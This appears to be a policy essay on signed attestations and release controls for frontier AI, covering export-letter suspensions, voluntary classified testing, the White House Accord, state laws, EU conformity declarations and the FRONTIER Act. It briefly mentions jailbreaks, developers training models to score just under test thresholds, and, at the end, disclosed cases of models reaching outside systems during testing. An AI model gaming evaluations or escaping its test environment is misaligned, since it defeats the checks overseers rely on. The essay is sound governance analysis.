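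The other objection is that buyers will go elsewhere. Allies and American companies said so about the diffusion rule, and China's declining interest in the H200 seems to support them. But Beijing wanted to build up its own chip industry whatever the conditions were, and Nvidia never explained why it stopped. The smuggling cases are evidence against the objection, because buyers with a good substitute would have no reason to pay for relabelled chips and false papers. Switching to Chinese chips is also risky for buyers in other countries. In May 2025 the bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with controlled technology.

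The objection is probably stronger for ordinary buyers in countries like Malaysia or Brazil, who don't need the best chips and may dislike giving customer lists to an American exporter. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that already needed licences before the five joined them. Imposing a long list of conditions on all of them would lose the most goodwill in the places where the security gain is smallest.

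A condition therefore has the most force while the buyer still wants something. The H200 certifications are signed before the first shipment and never renewed, so they use the seller's leverage only at the start. A drafter could instead split an order into quarterly batches and make each batch after the first depend on a new declaration about the chips already delivered and a check of a sample of them. A buyer that had moved the first batch to another country would have to lie again, with inspectors on site, to get the second.

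## What is signed before a model is released

A developer can release a model in the United States without anyone's signature, since no federal law requires a licence, test or certificate first. But the government has other powers, and in June 2026 it used one to take Anthropic's two strongest models off the market for almost three weeks.

### How the Commerce Department stopped two models

On 12 June the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that a particular export needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that the letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, covered the Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could use them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping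 US Order* (2026) reported the next day that the company had switched both models off for every customer to ensure compliance. A company that sells access over the internet usually can't reliably tell a customer's nationality, so the restriction on foreign users ended access for US customers too.

Export law normally governs transfers of sensitive technology, but the letter extended it to people who merely use a model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this extension unprecedented.

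The government did not publish the letter, so the public learned of its contents mostly from Anthropic. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the company said officials were worried about reported "jailbreaks", which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic disputed how serious these were, and without the letter outsiders had little evidence for judging the dispute.

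The department first eased the order by letting Anthropic release the models to specific trusted partners. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited his officials' evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic had added safeguards by then, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

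Anthropic got its models back by satisfying one department once, with a promise about the future. The main difference from a recurring attestation is that the permission continues until an official notices a breach and acts on it. If Anthropic had weakened one of the new safeguards in September, the permission would not have lapsed automatically. Under a quarterly attestation, somebody would have had to sign around the end of September that the safeguards still worked, and the licence requirement would have come back if nobody could.

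The arrangement was also private between two parties, so another developer that wanted to avoid the same treatment couldn't look up which safeguards would satisfy the department. It covered the models as they stood in June, and Anthropic has replaced Fable 5 twice since then.

One-off deals have an advantage in an emergency because officials and engineers can agree within days on a fix for a particular jailbreak that no statute could have described in advance. A drafter could keep this speed and still require the company to sign a statement every three months that the fix remains in place.

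### Voluntary access for the government

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced models and cybersecurity. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) notes that the administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process:

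1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for how well a model can hack, and choose a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model crosses the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

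One section of the order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. But the disclaimer limits only that section, and the Commerce Department's letter ten days later relied on export law.

The 60 days ran out on 1 August, and on 4 August officials went through the resulting framework with the large developers at the White House. The final text is not public. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only companies that might take part would know the details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this. In a coalition letter on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation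 (2026) urged Trump to release the framework.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a published threshold would show attackers what to aim for and let developers train a model to score just under it. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* points out that secrecy may leave a developer unaware of where the threshold lies until the government has designated its model. The case for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker, because a public rule on who decides, how fast and with what right of reply would reveal nothing about hacking.

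No one in this process attests that a model is safe. The NSA director's designation is a finding that a model is good at hacking. A developer's announcement that it "took part" doesn't show whether it gave the government 30 days or an afternoon.

Taking part may be less optional than the order suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. After June, a developer that declined could reasonably fear another letter, and agencies can favour participants when they buy.

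### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording. Each company committed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.
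2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The Accord has no legal force, no agency supervises it, and it carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Infosecurity Magazine reports that he told journalists AI companies should police themselves. National Law Review lists questions the Accord leaves open, including who counts as independent, how auditors should test, and whether anybody outside the company sees the results.

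The design is sensible and similar to how banks work, but it lacks most parts of an attestation scheme. The auditor reports to the company's own board, no outsider receives a signed statement, and the company loses no benefit if the auditor finds problems. A company could truthfully announce that it had completed an outside audit even if the auditor had found that half the controls didn't work. Because the announcement would be true, state attorneys general might not be able to treat it as consumer deception, as they might a plainly false one.

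According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The December deadline is the most useful, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company for its auditor's name and treat silence as a bad sign. But four weeks is very little time to negotiate what an auditor may see. Anthropic and OpenAI could name the assessors they already host, whose terms leave large gaps.

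### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

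| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | A safety framework, reviewed every year, and a report with each new or substantially modified model | A safety framework and related disclosures |
| What it sends the state | A summary of risks from its own internal use of models, normally every three months | Reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
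| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Who checks | Nobody routinely | The new office oversees developers, with no yearly outside audit |
| False statements | Illegal if materially false or misleading, unless made reasonably and in good faith | The attorney general can sue |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

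Both states' disclosure laws require developers to make statements about themselves and are enforced with fines, but neither law stops a release because a statement is missing or alarming. California makes it harder for a developer to loosen its framework quietly and then truthfully sign that it complied, because the developer must publish any materially changed version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

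A $1 million fine is small for companies of this size. Suppose a false account of its tests lets a developer release a model a month early and earn $300 million in profit that month. The developer keeps the profit even if prosecutors catch it, so the threshold from the earlier calculation is B ÷ F, or 300 ÷ 1. Any threshold above 1 means that lying is profitable even when detection is certain. Prosecutors might find several violations, and the scandal could cost far more than the fine, but a developer that expects no scandal has only the fines to weigh against the profit.

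Illinois's SB 315 is the closest of the three to a checked attestation. Tam's *United States* describes its yearly independent audits of compliance, which begin in 2028. These audits test whether a developer followed its rules, which two auditors can usually agree on, but not whether the rules were any good. Tam also mentions a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. These measures may do as much for honesty as a higher fine would.

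California has administered its law for less than a year, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in carrying it out will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. One choice that matters for attestation is how much detail officials accept in a quarterly summary. If they accept "we identified no significant risks" four quarters in a row, other developers will learn to submit the same sentence.

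### Europe's declaration of conformity

The European Union's AI Act requires a signed declaration before a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, reaches the market. In this EU declaration of conformity, the company that supplies the system states that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, and takes legal responsibility for that claim. The company must keep the declaration for ten years and show it to national authorities on request.

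For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the supplier assesses its own system. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI inside products, such as medical devices, that already need outside certification. Self-assessment comes from European product law, under which manufacturers have long declared that their toys and machines are safe.

The declaration has no fixed renewal date, so it isn't a recurring attestation. The supplier must keep it up to date and reassess the system after a substantial modification, but the supplier itself initially decides whether such a modification has occurred. Certificates from outside bodies do expire, after four or five years depending on the type of system.

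EU legislators have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original date for the listed uses was August 2026, so companies have almost no practical experience with the declarations.

Frontier developers generally won't sign the declaration, because it covers systems sold for a particular purpose. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties to document their models and, for the most capable ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on a large developer's model therefore signs for the whole tool, although it depends on the developer for much of the evidence. Small resellers to the US government are in the same position.

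In Europe, breaching a supplier's main duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Giving authorities incorrect information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. For a company with €20 billion of turnover, the maximum fine for breaching the main duties would be €600 million, enough to outweigh the gain in the example above if detection is more likely than not.

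### The FRONTIER Act's signatures

The FRONTIER Act would add federal signatures to this patchwork. The July House text sorts companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations into three tiers. All of them would have to publish a report with each new model. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over the past three years, would also need a yearly audit. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The government could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models would fall outside the law unless Congress amended it.

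| Signature | Signer | How often | What it vouches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit report | Lead auditor | Yearly | The results of checking whether the developer followed its own framework |
| Assessment report | The verifier's lead partner | At least every six months | The report is accurate and omits nothing material, and the verifier was qualified, free of conflicts and followed the rules |
| Opinion on the developer's response | The verifier's lead partner | Within 21 days of each assessment report reaching the developer | Whether the developer's fixes are adequate |

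The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it. Within 14 days, the developer describes how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to give its opinion. By day 30, the developer must send the department a summary that includes this opinion and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

The signer is a professional from outside the company, which is better than an officer of the developer. But the developer chooses the verifier, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old rules. The bill tries to offset this by requiring the department to revoke the verifier's licence if a model they approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. That gives verifiers a strong reason to check carefully, but also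 a reason to fill reports with warnings, because they could lose their licence over any warning they leave out. A reader faced with 200 warnings won't know which ones the verifier believes.

The bill sets no fine for a verifier that lies, although the general federal law against false statements to the government would apply. It also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few firms might want the work without this protection, but the protection removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

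Whoever signs the assessment report attests that it is accurate and complete, and an investigator could check both. The opinion uses a much looser standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

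Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $300 billion of benefits and thinks the worst plausible catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm. The model passes if the chance of that catastrophe is below 3%. One careful verifier might estimate 1% and another 4%, and nobody could prove either wrong, even after a catastrophe. The test compares two forecasts, so developers will look for verifiers who are optimistic about both.

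The standard has a second defect that better forecasting wouldn't fix. At the verifier's estimate of 1%, the expected harm is $100 billion. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the chance would prevent $50 billion of that harm, but the standard doesn't require it because the model's benefits already outweigh the risk. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable danger its developer may leave in place. British workplace safety law instead requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Congress could add a similar test, requiring developers to adopt any safeguard unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

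Counting benefits is defensible, because a fixed cap on risk could block a model that would save many lives in medicine. People accept some danger from cars and drugs because of their benefits. The problem is that the bill would have a private firm make this trade-off for everyone, and the people who would bear the risk do not hire the firm.

**What happens if the verifier won't approve.** Little happens automatically, and the bill sets no specific penalty for going ahead after a verifier has called the fixes inadequate. The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing the verifier access, misleading the department or breaking its own framework. In the earlier example, a false release report left uncorrected for a year might cost $365 million. That is more than the $300 million gain, but lying would still be profitable on average if the chance of detection were below 82%.

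Only an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by a final one. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face ten years in prison. A finding of "inadequate" falls well short of "imminent", so a verifier could sign an unfavourable opinion every six months for years without the model being stopped.

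The small consequence of an unfavourable opinion makes it easier for verifiers to be candid, since their client wouldn't lose a product. With a modest change, Congress could keep most of that candour and make recurring attestation a true condition of release. It could bar a very large developer from releasing a model stronger than its existing ones unless the verifier's latest opinion was favourable and less than six months old. Existing products would keep running, so an unfavourable opinion could block only the next release.

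Six months is the maximum interval between a verifier's reports, and the verifier can choose to report more often. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the verifier must send a supplementary report within seven days. This is a good trigger because the verifier acts on it rather than the developer, although the verifier still has to notice the new information. The department can also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. The bill doesn't require these repeat assessments, and if a future administration ordered none, verifiers would soon know that their findings weren't being checked this way.

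The emergency powers would also change the process used in June, but perhaps less than they seem to. The Secretary would have to write down the facts behind a final order, publish it with any necessary redactions, send Congress a copy within three days and give the developer a hearing if it asked for one. The bill makes this the only way for the government to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June, however, Lutnick's stated ground was diversion, the risk that the models might reach the wrong people. A Secretary could probably use that ground again to restrict a model by unpublished letter.

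### The proposals after the midterms

Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, has been rewriting it. The original version would have stopped states from enforcing new obligations on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, displacing much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that stricter state laws would survive under the revision she outlined on 19 November. When the article appeared ten days later, the full revised text was not yet out.

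Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would license advanced models and require approval before release. Two House Democrats and a Republican published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues note that under both proposals and the revised FRONTIER Act, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. They also find that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

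Of these, the MONITOR Act comes nearest to making an official accountable for a model's safety. Anthropic has also asked Congress for a law of this general kind. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a company statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two of Anthropic's products had just been suspended by an unpublished letter, so it has obvious reasons to want such a process, as do its competitors.

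*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would instead have government scientists and security agencies spend six months writing a scale of hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have required safeguards, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the AI companies, as in bank and nuclear supervision, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

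An attestation based on safety levels would be much better worded. If a developer signs the statement "Our model is at level 3, and we have every safeguard on the level 3 list", an examiner can test it line by line, and the government makes the hard judgement about acceptable risk when it writes the list. The weak point is the claim about the model's level. A germ's hazard level rarely changes, but a model can become more dangerous when somebody gives it new tools or finds a better way to prompt it. Developers would also argue hard for a lower level. A rule that put a model at the higher level whenever its tests were inconclusive would remove much of their incentive to argue.

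None of this is law, and the bills in the current Congress expire when it ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress, according to Lau and colleagues. If they hold exactly that many, a bill will need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that is probably achievable for an AI bill but expects a presidential veto to be much harder to overcome. With the same seats, overriding one would take at least 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin suggests starting with measures both parties already like, such as protecting model weights from theft. A yearly or quarterly attestation on weight security would fit that approach better than a licence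 for every model.

### Arguments over mandatory vetting

Supporters of mandatory rules argue that companies can't be trusted to judge their own products when billions of dollars are at stake. A developer that releases a dangerous model collects the revenue, while the public bears most of the harm. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. Nat Purser, of a research institute that wants compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. Mandatory rules would also help cautious companies, because binding every American developer weakens the excuse that competitors won't pause. The rules wouldn't bind Chinese developers, however.

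The June suspension is another argument for a statute, even for people who dislike regulation. The government has shown that it will stop a model when it is worried enough, so the realistic alternatives are a known procedure with deadlines and appeals, or another surprise letter.

Opponents worry first that releases would slow down. The June order's stated policy was to avoid "overly burdensome regulation", and it treats advanced models partly as a means of defence, because they find software flaws that defenders can then fix. Holding back a model for a month also delays those fixes. Some of the burden would fall on smaller developers, which have fewer lawyers and less access to officials.

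Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the model. Suppose holding a release for 30 days costs the public $2 billion in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The hold is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. That is very unlikely for a model weaker than one already on sale, but a hold on the first model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon easily might do it. The cost of delay is therefore a good argument against vetting every release, but it does little to weaken the case for vetting the strongest models.

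Capacity is a more practical problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to require testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. Under the proposal, the centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The institute concluded that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the centre has the staff to keep up. If the centre can test 24 models a year and developers want to release 36, a deadline lets 12 out untested each year, whereas without a deadline the queue grows by 12 a year. Testing only new models that are the strongest yet would help here too. The institute also warned that wording can stall a law. Four years after Congress told operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of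 a reportable incident.

Requiring approval before each release would also give the government the same kind of leverage over a developer as frequent renewals do. This is a serious objection, and supporters of licensing often give it too little attention. Written findings, short deadlines and a right to go to court would reduce the danger. Giving the decision to technical staff whom the president can't easily dismiss would also help, although recent court rulings have made such protection harder to write into law.

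A release gate's biggest weakness may be its timing. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which models reached outside systems during testing, and no check at the time of sale would have prevented those. The July text of the FRONTIER Act handles this better than a simple licence to release would, because its assessments and emergency orders also cover models that a company uses only internally. As with weight security, the attestation should first be signed when training finishes, then renewed for as long as anyone is running the model.
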